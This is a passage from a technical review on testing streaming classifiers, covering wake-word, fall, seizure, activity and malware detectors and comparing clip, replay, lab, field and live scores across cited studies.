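| Network | Missed, clips | False acceptances, clips | Missed, stream | False alarms per hour, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.8% | 0.98% | 4.5% | 0.47 |
| Compressed | 22.6% | 1.02% | 6.7% | 0.26 |

Both networks missed far fewer wake words on the stream, although its limit on false positives looks much harder to meet. At ten decisions a second, a detector that accepted 1% of windows would produce 360 false positives an hour. One reason for the fewer misses is that the detector has several chances to catch each wake word. If the phrase lasts a second, about six successive windows contain all of it, and only one of them needs a good score.

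The clip and stream scores are not directly comparable, because the clip scores are averages over 35 short words such as "up" and "go", while the stream used the longer phrase "Hey Snips" from another dataset. A longer phrase is probably easier to tell apart from other speech. The two networks are also hard to compare on the stream. The compressed network missed more phrases but raised fewer false alarms, and the full network might have done the same with a higher threshold.

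Kim's streams were also artificial, made by joining separate utterances end to end, with half a second of silence between them in one stream and none in the other. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) found that relying on clips that end exactly where the speech ends misdirected the development of software that decides when a speaker has finished. Such clips test a situation that never occurs in a live conversation. The study's replay instead uses continuous stretches of recorded meetings, with every pause at its original length.

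A fairer comparison comes from Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, who tested the same networks on clips and on a stream. Their detector listens for ten spoken commands, such as "stop", through a microphone mounted on a drone. They trained it with the rotor noise of one drone and tested it with that of another. For the stream, they played 4.4 hours of rotor noise without speech to count false alarms, and inserted a command every three seconds to count hits. The table compares four ways of preparing the sound, with commands about as loud as the noise:

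| Features | Accuracy, clips | False alarms per hour at the same threshold | Commands detected at one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain frequency bands | 89.6% | 0.8 | 84.2% |
| Recent noise level subtracted | 89.7% | 7.7 | 75.3% |
| Average of each band subtracted | 89.6% | 8.2 | 74.9% |
| Recent noise level as an extra input | 91.0% | 1.0 | 85.5% |

The first three perform almost equally well on clips. On the stream, the two that subtract something raise about ten times as many false alarms, and raising their thresholds enough to prevent this makes them miss many more commands. Lin and colleagues explain that subtraction removes the loudness information that helps distinguish plain noise from a faint word.

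The clip test also included noise without speech, and both kinds of subtraction roughly doubled the error rate on those clips, from 3.6% to about 7%. This lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points because noise was one of 12 equally common classes in the test, whereas in use it makes up nearly all of the stream.

The error rate on clips also overestimates the number of false alarms. At ten decisions a second, 3.6% would mean about 1,300 false positives an hour, but the detector with plain features raised only 0.8 false alarms an hour. On clips, the network had to choose the most likely class, however low its score, whereas on the stream it raised an alarm only if the score, averaged over three windows, exceeded 0.7 twice in a row.

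According to *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, a 2025 review, clip scores correlate highly with streaming scores. This is compatible with Lin's results, because a high correlation across many networks lets a developer discard the bad ones but doesn't help much in choosing between features whose clip scores differ by a tenth of a point.

### Clustered errors and the choice of a fall detector

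Aderinola and colleagues examined the same problem in fall detection. They used 145 real falls by 41 people who wore a sensor on the lower back, with each fall in the middle of a 20-minute recording. They trained five standard classifiers on data from 32 of these people, at four window lengths from 3 to 60 seconds, and tested them with five-fold cross-validation that kept each person's data in a single fold.

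They scored every trained classifier in two ways. For the window score, they cut one window around each known fall and sampled other windows from the rest of the recording. For the replay, they moved the window through the whole recording in one-second steps, merged detections less than a minute apart, and counted an alarm as correct if it overlapped the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

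| Classifier | F1, windows | F1, replay | False-positive windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
| MiniRocket | 0.68 | 0.74 | 2.86 |
| Catch22 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| ResNet | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.07 |

The two F1 scores count different things, so only the rankings are comparable. QUANT was best on average by both methods. But Aderinola and colleagues found that the best classifier differed between the methods in 6 of the 20 combinations of window length and fold. In five of those, QUANT had the best window score, while MiniRocket or ResNet did best in the replay.

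The last column explains most of this. Suppose two detectors each find 8 of 10 falls, but the first makes 4 isolated false positives and the second makes 12 in two bursts. If we count errors by window, the first has an F1 score of 0.73 and the second 0.53. If we count by alarm, each burst is one false alarm, so the second detector's score rises to 0.80 while the first's stays at 0.73. ResNet gained the most from replay because its errors came in bursts.

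The alarm count is the right one for a wearer, but the disagreement matters less in practice because the bursts came mainly with windows of 30 and 60 seconds, and every classifier did best in replay with 3 or 10 seconds. At those shorter lengths the two methods would probably agree more often. Changing the scoring rule to accept earlier alarms also changed 12 of 100 scores, by up to 0.065, which is almost as large as the gap between MiniRocket and ExtraTrees in replay.

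On the nine people Aderinola and colleagues had set aside, QUANT found 16 of 21 falls in replay, up from 15 in the window test, while ExtraTrees dropped from 15 to 14 and ResNet from 14 to 12. Replay windows start at fixed times, so the impact can be up to half a second from where it always sits in the window test. This may be why ExtraTrees and ResNet, which used 3-second windows, lost some falls. Replay may also find extra falls, because it counts a detection from any window that overlaps the accepted period. With only 21 falls, differences of one or two could also be chance.

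Only the replay shows how much a lower threshold increases false alarms per hour. QUANT detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day. Lowering the threshold until it detected 94% raised the rate to 3.4 an hour, or about 82 a day. Most wearers would probably stop using the wristband well before the rate got that high.

### How preparation and scoring change seizure results

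Seizure detection is well suited to replay because hospitals record patients continuously for days. *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection* (Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2023) used 983 hours of EEG from 24 patients to measure the effect of several choices that researchers often don't report. Seizures made up 0.32% of the recorded time. The classifier was a random forest, trained separately for each patient on 4-second windows.

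They first compared the detector's results on a subset with equal amounts of seizure and background to its results on the full recordings. It found practically every seizure in the balanced subset and between 80% and 95% in the full recordings. But it also gave many more false alarms per day on the subset, so balancing the data made the detector look better at finding seizures and worse at ignoring the background.

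Pale and colleagues give two reasons for the extra false alarms. A detector trained on the balanced subset learns from very little background, and researchers must scale its errors up to a daily rate. If a patient has eight one-minute seizures, the subset contains eight minutes of background, and one false alarm in it scales up to 180 a day. Since the training data changed along with the test data, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

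Pale and colleagues also compared leaving out one seizure at a time with time-ordered training. Leaving one out raised the F1 score for whole seizures by 3% to 7%. They attribute this to training on future data and advise against it. However, the time-ordered detector also had less data to learn from, especially for the early seizures, which may explain part of the difference. The time-ordered score is still the relevant one for a device that learns as it records, because it includes those early days with little data.

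Precision also depended on how often the researchers retrained the detector. It dropped sharply when they retrained only after each new seizure, because many hours of unfamiliar background could pass between seizures. Retraining every one or four hours brought precision back up.

A longer stride meant fewer decisions and therefore fewer false positives. Precision rose as the stride grew from 0.5 seconds towards 4 seconds, then fell because the detector began to miss seizures too. Fewer decisions therefore do not necessarily make a larger share of the alarms correct.

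Scoring the same output by duration and by episode also gave different results. If a detector marks 45 seconds of a 60-second seizure and also produces three false detections of three seconds each, its sensitivity by duration is 75% and its precision is 83% (45/54). By episode, its sensitivity is 100% and its precision is 25%. Similarly, in Pale's results, sensitivity by episode was nearly perfect, but precision was lower by episode than by duration because many of the false positives were short. Pale recommends reporting both scores.

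Averaging precision over the parts of a recording can hide a large number of false alarms in one part. Suppose a recording has ten parts with one seizure each, and the detector finds them all. It raises no false alarms in nine parts and 90 in the tenth. The average precision over the ten parts is 90%, but only 10 of the 100 alarms are correct. Pale and colleagues advise joining the output of all parts in time order before calculating the score.

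Even this careful replay was not fully realistic. They cleaned the signal with a zero-phase filter, which normally needs later readings.

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reports the hardest replay of this kind, a competition that ran 28 finished detectors, submitted by their developers, over 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients. No developer had access to these recordings. The winner found 37% of seizures, with a precision of 29% and 1.34 false alarms a day. The rest of the top five raised up to 14 a day. The developers' own figures had been notably better. New patients and different recording equipment probably account for much of that gap, so even a detector tested by streaming replay on familiar data could have done worse here.

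### Why replay can raise or lower a score

A smartwatch system in *WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scored higher when the researchers counted whole actions instead of single windows. The system learned to detect habits such as nail-biting from a few examples. Twenty-six people repeated each action for ten seconds at a time, with five seconds of rest or other movement in between. The classifier classified a 5-second window every 0.1 seconds, and the system reported an action after three positive windows in a row. With ten training examples, the F1 score was 0.688 for single windows and 0.873 for whole actions. With one example, the scores were 0.571 and 0.748.

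The smoothing rule probably contributed little, because three successive windows share 96% of their readings. Counting actions rather than windows matters more, because a ten-second action contains about 50 full windows and the system needs only three positives in a row to detect it. Many windows also contain both action and rest, and a classifier can easily get those wrong without missing the action.

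This leniency makes false alarms more likely during a normal day. The pauses in the study lasted only five seconds, so each left little time for a false alarm. But an hour without nail-biting has 36,000 windows, and any three misclassified in a row would set off a reminder. The action-level score is therefore a poor measure of how often the watch would interrupt its wearer for no reason.

de Seta, Toppi and colleagues (2022), in *Cortico-muscular coupling to control a hybrid brain-computer interface*, had less flattering results when they replayed their recordings. They combined brain and muscle signals to detect when stroke patients tried to move a hand, so that a rehabilitation device could respond at once. In the offline test, each trial contributed one second from the middle of the movement or of the rest period. The area under the curve was between 0.93 and 0.98 (this is the probability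 that the classifier gives a random movement window a higher score than a random rest window).

To replay the recordings, de Seta and colleagues moved a one-second window through each eight-second trial in steps of 0.125 seconds and required two positive windows in a row. The detector then responded correctly in about 84% of trials and too early in about 15%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a drop is expected because each trial contains many windows that could be misclassified. The four seconds of preparation at the start of each trial contained about 25 windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong in 22% of trials.

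Requiring more positive windows in a row increased the number of hits, although smoothing often reduces it. When patients tried to grasp with the affected hand, the hit rate rose from 68% with one window to 79% with three, while the average delay doubled from 0.34 to 0.68 seconds. Hits increased because an early response made the whole trial a false positive, so each early response that smoothing prevented left another chance for a hit in that trial.

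Replay does not remove leakage either. De Seta and colleagues appear to have chosen the two best signals for each person using all the trials, including those they later replayed, so the replay score may still be somewhat too high.

### Running the replay on the device

Most replays run on an ordinary computer, but developers can also run them on the device itself. The industry consortium MLCommons added a streaming wake-word test to version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny, its set of tests for very small processors, and published that version's results in September 2025. The older keyword test in MLPerf Tiny scores separate clips and requires 90% accuracy.

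The new test uses 20 minutes of synthesised audio with music, speech and traffic noise, in which the wake word "Marvin" occurs 50 times. A separate circuit board plays the audio to the device in real time and records when the device signals a detection. A detection counts only if it comes within one second of the end of the word. The board also measures power consumption and the share of time the processor is busy. The device has to compute its own features, which a connected computer did in earlier versions of the test.

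To pass, a device may raise at most 8 false alarms and miss at most 8 wake words, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. That allows 24 false alarms an hour, 48 times Kim's limit, and a miss rate of 16%, which would be very annoying in a home. The test is meant to compare the speed and energy use of different chips, so these limits only ensure that nobody gains speed by making the detector too inaccurate.

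Lin and colleagues also replayed a short test set on the drone's own computer, which made the same decisions as the desktop. With the smaller network, it took about 3 milliseconds to process every 100 milliseconds of sound. Most of the delay came from the alarm rule, which had to wait about 200 milliseconds for two windows to agree.

### Sounds, faults and reactions that a recording lacks

A replay can only measure false alarms on the kinds of background sound in the recording. Lin's detector with plain features raised about one false alarm an hour on rotor noise. When the researchers replayed two hours of recordings in which a loudspeaker played other sounds near the drone, it responded 27 times an hour to sounds such as footsteps and alarms, and 143 times an hour to speech. Some of that speech contained real command words, so not all of those responses were errors. Adding other sounds and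 words to the training data roughly halved both rates. The 4.4 hours of rotor noise had not revealed the problem, and more hours of the same noise would not have revealed it either.

Aderinola's recordings are similarly limited, because each covers only the ten minutes or so before and after a fall. The false-alarm rate may be quite different over a normal week. Tests on recordings of daily life can partly address this.

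A replayed file also bypasses the sensor, so it will not reveal a blocked microphone, a loose electrode or readings lost to a low battery unless the same fault happened during the recording. Developers can simulate faults, but only those they anticipate. For example, when Lin and colleagues changed the volume of the test clips by up to 20 decibels, the accuracy of their smaller network with plain features fell from 86.3% to 59.2%.

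Finally, the classifier's decisions can't change what happens next in a recording. When a real drone recognizes the command "up", its rotors speed up and the noise changes. Lin and colleagues found that detectors relying on the noise level of the previous two seconds lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy when the throttle changed just before a command. A replay can't test these detectors on noise changes caused by their own decisions. Users also react to errors. Someone whose command fails may repeat it more loudly, which could help the classifier, while someone using a prosthetic hand may tense the whole forearm, which could make the next decision worse.

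## Classifiers trained in the laboratory and tested in the field

Many recordings used in replays show volunteers performing a list of activities on request, which makes the replays less realistic. To find out how much this matters, researchers train a classifier on such laboratory data and test it on data from the field, which here means people's homes, workplaces or own computers. A lower score in the field than in the laboratory suggests distribution shift, although the two tests often differ in other ways. Some researchers then train a second classifier on field data to see how much of the loss they can recover.

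*Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity*, a 2026 review of accelerometer-based classifiers, found that only 42.2% of studies had tested them in real-world settings. It reports accuracy losses of 3.1% to 16.2%, but several studies have found far larger losses.

### Instructed and everyday movement

For *In-lab versus at-home activity recognition in ambulatory subjects* (2017), Albert, Azeze and colleagues recorded 13 people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, who wore an accelerometer on the waist while lying, sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs and using a wheelchair. They did this in the laboratory under supervision and at home three times a day. In ten-fold cross-validation on the laboratory data, the classifier labelled 91.6% of the 10-second windows correctly. When it was trained on the laboratory data and tested on the home data, its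 accuracy was 54.6%. Training on home data raised this to 85.9%.

The same people appear in both sets of recordings, so unfamiliar wearers can't explain the drop. Albert and colleagues suggest that patients move in a more stereotyped way when someone is watching them. But at home, the classifier labelled 60 of the 350 windows of lying as standing, and 36 of the 128 windows of wheelchair use as lying. Lying down turns a waist sensor by about 90 degrees relative to gravity, so a slightly different way of moving is unlikely to cause these mistakes. A strap worn at a different angle could cause them, and so could wrong labels, since a researcher assigned the labels by looking at the acceleration signal and the expected order of activities, without video.

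The drop can be smaller. In *Performance Evaluation of State of the Art Systems for Physical Activity Classification*, Awais, Palmerini and colleagues (2016) compared three published systems on data from sixteen older people, after excluding four who lacked usable data from the wrist sensor. The participants sat, stood, walked and lay down in a laboratory furnished as a smart home, then went about their routines later that day with a camera on the chest. The researchers used 5-second windows and always tested on a person whose data they had left out of training. The best system's accuracy fell from 96.4% in the laboratory to 92.3% in the field. The other two fell from 94.7% to 90.6% and from 83.7% to 77.7%. Training on field data raised the two better systems to 95.4% and 93.4% but did not help the weakest one.

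The loss of 4 to 6 points is small compared with the 37 points in the spinal-cord study, although the paper's abstract says that performance "highly deteriorates". The task was also easier, with four common activities, several sensors on the body and both sessions on one day. The loss was larger when Awais and colleagues used only the lower-back sensor.

In *Workplace activity classification from shoe-based movement sensors*, Fridolfsson, Arvidsson and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 35 volunteers who performed a set of activities for a few minutes each, then followed 29 workers in a factory and a warehouse for an average of 48 minutes. The best classifier's accuracy dropped from 83% on the volunteers to 43% on the workers. Much of the drop came from walking, as the classifier recognised only 22% of the workers' walking. The volunteers had walked outdoors, but had climbed stairs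 and carried a 15 kg weight indoors at lower speeds. Many of the workers took only a few slow steps between machines, which the classifier tended to label as stairs or carrying.

Nearly all the workplace data (99%) consisted of walking, standing or sitting, so the other classes had very low base rates. When the classifier labelled a window as carrying, it was right only 0.7% of the time. Merging sitting with standing, and going upstairs with going downstairs, raised the field accuracy to 71%. With these merged classes, the classifier is useful for measuring how much someone walks at work, but not for warning them that they have carried too much.

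Laboratory scores were also a poor guide to which classifier would work best in the field, so a developer who relies on them alone could choose the wrong one. Fridolfsson and colleagues tried three classifiers whose laboratory accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. In the workplace, the random forest scored 43.0%, the support vector machine 35.7% and nearest neighbours 29.6%. (A support vector machine, or SVM, separates classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples on either side.) In the spinal-cord study, naive Bayes went from best in the laboratory to worst at home, where nearest neighbours, the worst in the laboratory, was a close second.

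### Behaviour without a script

Young children's activities are especially hard to classify because they change every few seconds. Ahmadi, Pavey and Trost (2020) report in *Machine Learning Models for Classifying Physical Activity in Free-Living Preschool Children* that the accuracy of their earlier classifiers fell by 10 to 20 percentage points from about 80% outside the laboratory, and that the classifiers recognised walking only 8% to 15% of the time. The researchers suspected that their 15-second windows were so long that they often contained several activities.

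Researchers filmed 31 children aged three to five during 20 minutes of free play and trained new classifiers on those recordings, testing on each child in turn after training on the others. Lengthening the window from 1 to 15 seconds raised the share of windows containing more than one activity from 9% to 50%, but F1 scores also rose. The lowest score with 1-second windows was 62.6%, and the highest with 15-second windows was 86.4%. Most of the improvement came by the time windows reached 10 seconds.

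This result does not show that long windows follow a child's behaviour more closely, because Ahmadi and colleagues followed the usual convention of labelling a mixed window with its most frequent activity. If a child walks for six seconds of a 15-second window and plays quietly for the rest, a classifier that misses the walk is still scored as correct for the whole window. With 1-second windows, the same mistake would count as six errors.

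In the laboratory part of the older adults' study, by contrast, the best system did better with short windows, scoring 98.4% with 1-second windows and 94.6% with 10-second windows. As in Banos's fitness recordings, several sensors captured the whole posture at any moment. The children's classifiers relied mainly on the overall size of the acceleration, which hides the angle of the body, so they needed more time to recognise a movement pattern. This may explain why the two studies disagree.

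The best classifiers trained on free play scored 80.6% at the wrist and 85.9% at the hip, compared with 60.2% and 64.4% for the laboratory-trained ones, and recognised most of the walking. Some of the new classifiers also used features from the two windows before the current one and the two after it. With 15-second windows, a live device would have to wait another 30 seconds to compute these features. At the hip, they made no significant difference with windows of 5 seconds or more, so a developer could leave them out.

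In *WatchHAR*, Yeon, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an even larger drop with a smartwatch classifier that uses motion and sound. They trained it on 15 people who performed 23 activities during video calls, and it was 90.4% accurate on people left out of training. They tested it on five other people as they went about their day, and its weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to how common each class is, was 28.5%. Further training on data from the same people and sessions raised the score to 56.7%.

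Neither dataset came from a laboratory, so scripting the activities probably mattered more than where they were recorded. A person asked to wash dishes for 30 seconds does nothing else, whereas someone washing up at home may also answer the phone and wipe the table. Yeon and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier labels, because a phone on the wearer's chest filmed only 25 seconds of every minute. But the retrained classifier scored twice as high against the same kind of labels, so noisy labels cannot be the whole explanation.

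### Real falls and simulated falls

Most developers of fall detectors use falls by young volunteers who drop onto a mattress. A volunteer knows that the fall is coming and has no reason to prevent it, whereas someone who trips at home grabs at furniture or tries to regain their balance. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls, mostly by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average. Their developers had reported an average of 91% on simulated falls, according to *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018). In the 2012 test, the number of false alarms on day-long recordings of three patients ranged from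 3 to 85 a day.

The algorithms apply fixed thresholds rather than learning from examples as a trained classifier does. Their developers mostly chose these thresholds using simulated falls. A typical algorithm checks whether the acceleration first drops below 0.6 g as the body starts to fall, then exceeds a higher limit on impact, and finally shows that the person is lying down. Many real falls fail one of these checks. Some patients landed on their knees or against a table and never lay flat, and a fall onto a bed or sofa produced only a weak impact.

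Each additional check makes an algorithm more likely to miss a real fall. If 85% of falls pass each of four independent checks, only 52% pass all four. Bagalà and colleagues likewise found that the more complex algorithms generally detected fewer falls.

Bagalà and colleagues used the 29 test falls to set the thresholds for two of the algorithms, so that both would detect every fall. Those two raised between 22 and 85 false alarms a day. The algorithm with the best balance between detecting falls and avoiding false alarms detected 83% of the falls and raised about five false alarms a day, while its developers had reported 100% and 0.6 a day. With only 29 falls, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% is about 65% to 92%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some patients fell several times.

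Specificity, the share of negative windows that a detector labels correctly, hides this problem. Bagalà and colleagues divided 168 hours of recordings into 10,050 one-minute windows and kept the 1,170 with enough movement. Their most balanced algorithm mislabelled 39 of these, for a specificity of 97%. If they had kept all the windows, the same 39 errors would have given a specificity of 99.6%. Broadley and colleagues therefore advise against any measure that requires counting non-falls, and recommend sensitivity, precision and the F1 score instead.

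### A laboratory-trained detector that caught most real falls

In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) also used only laboratory data for training, but their classifier detected 8 of 10 real falls. It raised 0.05 false alarms an hour in 214 hours of recordings from nine care-home residents, and 0.15 an hour in 172 hours from ten patients with the same rare brain disease. That is roughly one to four false alarms in 24 hours.

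Better simulations are one likely reason. Ten young volunteers learned to imitate videos of real falls in care homes, including trips, slips and badly shifted weight. In earlier experiments, volunteers had usually fallen forwards, backwards or sideways from a standing position, but about half of the falls in care homes happen while the person is walking. The volunteers also acted out near-falls, stumbling and recovering, which gave the classifier examples of sudden movement that should not set off an alarm.

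The classifier was also different. It was a support vector machine that used the mean and variance of each axis over 2.5 seconds. Because it can weigh these features against each other, it may still classify a soft landing as a fall if the body's angle changes enough, whereas a chain of fixed thresholds would reject the same fall if the impact was too weak. After each alarm, the system ignored the next 30 seconds, which turned a burst of false positives into a single false alarm.

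Aziz and colleagues did not test these choices separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Their sample was also very small. With 8 of 10 falls detected, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%, and both missed falls came from one patient. The best fixed-threshold algorithm had not done much worse, detecting 83% of its falls with about 0.21 false alarms an hour. The result shows that laboratory training can work in the field, but it is weak evidence that a trained classifier beats good thresholds.

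### Malware on users' computers

Alzaylaee and colleagues did not test their emulator-trained malware detectors on data from a real phone. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for Windows in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Their detectors use traces, which list the files, processes and system settings that a program creates or changes while it runs. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running malware safely. Kaya and colleagues obtained traces from two commercial sandboxes and about a million more from users' computers in over 100 countries. They used time-ordered validation, training on programs first seen before April 2018 and testing on later ones.

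At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector found about 95% of the malware in sandbox traces but only 17% in traces from users' computers. Training on traces from users' computers raised the field detection rate to 49%, even though that training set contained only about 500 malicious programs, compared with 46,400 from the larger sandbox.

Even the 17% figure is optimistic, because Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each detector and averaged the 20 that did best on the field test itself. A developer without field data would have to choose versions by their sandbox scores, and those versions found only 11% of the malware. The researchers also adjusted the threshold on each test set to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, so the whole loss appears as missed malware. If a developer kept the sandbox threshold, part of the loss could appear as extra false alarms.

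One of the four causes Kaya and colleagues examined is that programs on users' computers were harder to classify. Antivirus software first checks a program against known malware and inspects its code, so the behavioural detector judges only the programs that those checks could not settle. When the researchers resampled the sandbox test set to match the mix of malware families on users' computers, the same detector's score in the same sandbox fell from 93% to 63%. Harmless programs were also harder to classify. Windows Defender updates, for example, make sensitive changes to the system and can easily look malicious.

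Programs also behave differently from one computer to the next. The researchers measured the difference between two traces on a scale from 0 (nearly identical) to 1 (almost nothing in common). Traces of programs from the browser maker Opera differed by an average of 0.05 within one sandbox and 0.69 across users' computers. One reason is that nobody clicks on anything in a typical sandbox. The launcher for the game platform Roblox started games on users' computers but never in either sandbox.

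The sandbox data also contained misleading features. One sandbox probably had a Chinese web browser, Sogou Explorer, preinstalled, and malware that infects other programs attached itself to it. The browser's name appeared in 9% of the programs in that sandbox's training data, all malicious, but in 0.2% of the programs on users' computers, none malicious. Some malware quits early when it detects a sandbox, so the detector learned to treat very short traces as suspicious. On users' computers, short traces were no more likely to come from malware than longer ones.

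Wrong labels are the remaining cause. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as malware if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. By this rule, 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the field training data were malware, but none of the 29 in the test data were. When the researchers removed borderline programs from the test, the field-trained detector's score rose from 49% to 67%. But borderline programs are also harder to classify, so the rise overstates the effect of wrong labels. At least 97% of the training labels matched labels from several years later, so wrong labels probably mattered less than the other causes.

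After resampling, the sandbox-trained detector still scored 63% in the sandbox and 17% on users' computers. Varying behaviour and misleading features both contribute to this gap. Harmless programs that are harder to classify also contribute, because the researchers resampled only the malware. The experiment did not measure the effect of each cause separately.

### What the remedies for malware detectors achieved

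Kaya and colleagues tried to address each cause during training. They changed the sandbox-trained detector's training data to match the mix of malware families on users' computers, which raised its score from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight lowered the score slightly, probably because there were more than 600 families, some with unreliable names.

For the field-trained detector, they replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones. If $d$ antivirus engines flag a program, its label is

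$$y = \min\left(\left(\frac{d}{20}\right)^{0.75},\, 1\right)$$

A program flagged by six engines gets a label of 0.41 instead of 1, so the detector learns less from a doubtful case. This change raised the best detector's score from 49.5% to 50.6%. A more complex network gained almost 6 points, perhaps because it had memorized more of the wrong labels.

To make the detectors less sensitive to the computer on which a program runs, the researchers added a second goal to the training:

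$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean}\big(\cos(z_1, z_2)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the network's internal representations of two traces of the same program. Their cosine is largest when they point in the same direction, so the network reduces $L$ by ignoring differences between the two traces. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the cosine contributes to $L$. The change raised the sandbox-trained detector's score from 20.0% to 21.6% and the field-trained detector's from 50.6% to 51.8%.

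Refusing to classify unfamiliar programs did not solve the problem either. With a rule that left 15% of the sandbox traces unclassified, the detector left 68% of the malware traces from users' computers unclassified and caught only 26% of the rest.

More field data would probably help more than any of these remedies. In a separate experiment, detectors trained on a quarter, half and all of the field data found 35%, 41% and 46% of the malware. When less than about 30% of the field data was available, training on sandbox traces first and then adjusting only the last layer of the network on field data gained 3 to 5 points over training on the field data alone. With more field data, this method did worse than training on the field data alone.

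### How much training on field data recovers

The table compares the studies that tested both kinds of training. The last column gives the share of the drop from the laboratory to the field that disappeared after training on field data:

| Study | Laboratory-trained, laboratory test | Laboratory-trained, field test | Field-trained, field test | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert and colleagues, spinal cord injury | 91.6% | 54.6% | 85.9% | 85% |
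| Awais and colleagues, best system | 96.4% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 76% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, hip sensor | 80–82% | 64.4% | 85.9% | All |
| Yeon and colleagues, smartwatch | 90.4% | 28.5% | 56.7% | 46% |
| Kaya and colleagues, malware | 93.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% | 43% |

The shares are rough because, for the children's and smartwatch studies, the first column shows accuracy and the others show F1 scores. The smartwatch classifier was also trained further on field data instead of from scratch. Still, training on field data recovered most of the loss when the activities were few and broad, but less than half with 23 unscripted activities.

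The share of the loss recovered for malware is low partly because the sandbox test contained easier programs, which raised the starting score. On the same mix of malware families as in the field, the sandbox score was only 63.2%. Measured from that score, field training recovered about 71% of the loss. Much of the remaining gap to 93% was due to malware that would be hard for any detector to identify.

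The table includes no fall study because the tests of the 13 algorithms and of Aziz's classifier did not include a version trained on real falls. Data from real falls is very hard to collect. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, and Broadley and colleagues found that the median study of real falls had only 17.5 falls. Aderinola's classifiers were trained on real falls, but the recordings were too short to give comparable false-alarm rates. For now, simulating falls more realistically in the laboratory may be more practical than waiting to record enough real ones.

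### Why leakage and distribution shift are hard to separate

Leakage can make the drop from laboratory to field look larger than it is. Skovbjerg, Honoré and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Physical Behavior in Rehabilitation Using a Machine Learning–Based Algorithm*, trained a random forest to recognise 11 kinds of behaviour from a thigh sensor. They split 1-second windows that overlapped by half at random, and the average F1 score was 92.8%. When ten new people performed the same behaviours in their own order and at their own pace, the score fell to 57%. The score for running fell only from 100% to 89%, but the score for walking downstairs fell from 90% to 26%.

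Skovbjerg and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned how particular people move, since the random split put the same people in the training and test data. But the second test also let people choose their own order and pace, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the drop. A leave-one-subject-out cross-validation score on the original data would help to separate the two effects. If it were 75%, about 18 points of the drop would come from the random split and another 18 from the new setting.

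In the study of older adults, every test used a person left out of training, so the loss of 4 to 6 points is a fair estimate of the effect of changing the setting. The larger drops in other studies can't be attributed mainly to leakage, because those classifiers also had harder tasks and often fewer sensors. The workplace study changed the people as well as the setting. Its volunteers averaged 25 years old and about half were women, while the workers averaged 39 and were mostly men.

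Leakage can also exaggerate how much field training helps. The smartwatch classifier was trained further on data from the same sessions it was tested on, so its 56.7% may be higher than it would score on another day. In the spinal-cord study, the 91.6% and the 85.9% came from random folds and are probably too high, but the 54.6% does not have this problem. Since the participants repeated the activities three times a day at home, Albert and colleagues could have trained on two of the daily sessions and tested on the third to measure how well field training carries over to a new session.

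## Live tests with a person using the device

Researchers also run live tests, in which people use the classifier in real time to complete a task, because a recording cannot show how users react to the classifier's errors.

### The motion test

A common live test for muscle signals is the motion test, which Kuiken and colleagues introduced. A screen prompts the user to make a movement, such as a fist, and the classifier labels one window of the signal after another. The movement counts as complete once the classifier has made a set number of correct predictions, not necessarily consecutive, within a time limit.

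The test gives two main scores. The completion rate is the share of movements that users complete in time. Real-time accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, counted from the first prediction other than "rest" to the last one needed to complete the movement. A user who needs 25 predictions to get 20 correct ones has a real-time accuracy of 80%.

Users can pass the test by chance if it requires too few correct predictions. *BioPatRec* (Ortiz-Catalan, Brånemark and Håkansson, 2013) describes free software that runs the test with a prediction every 50 ms and a limit of 5 seconds, which allows about 100 predictions. A classifier that guessed at random among ten movements and rest would get about nine of the 100 predictions right. The original test required ten. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues found that users could reach that number by chance, so they raised it to 20.

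### Nine classifiers offline and live

In *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, Abbaspour and colleagues used this software to compare nine classifiers. Fifteen people with intact hands made ten hand and wrist movements while four pairs of electrodes recorded their forearm muscles. The participants held each movement for 3 seconds and repeated it three times. The researchers used 200 ms windows, within the usual compromise of 150 to 250 ms, and started a new one every 50 ms.

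The classifiers were trained on each person's own recordings. Each person then took the motion test once with every classifier, in random order, and had up to 10 seconds to produce 20 correct predictions.

| Classifier | Offline accuracy | Real-time accuracy | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 97.9% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 97.0% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
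| Decision tree | 92.2% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
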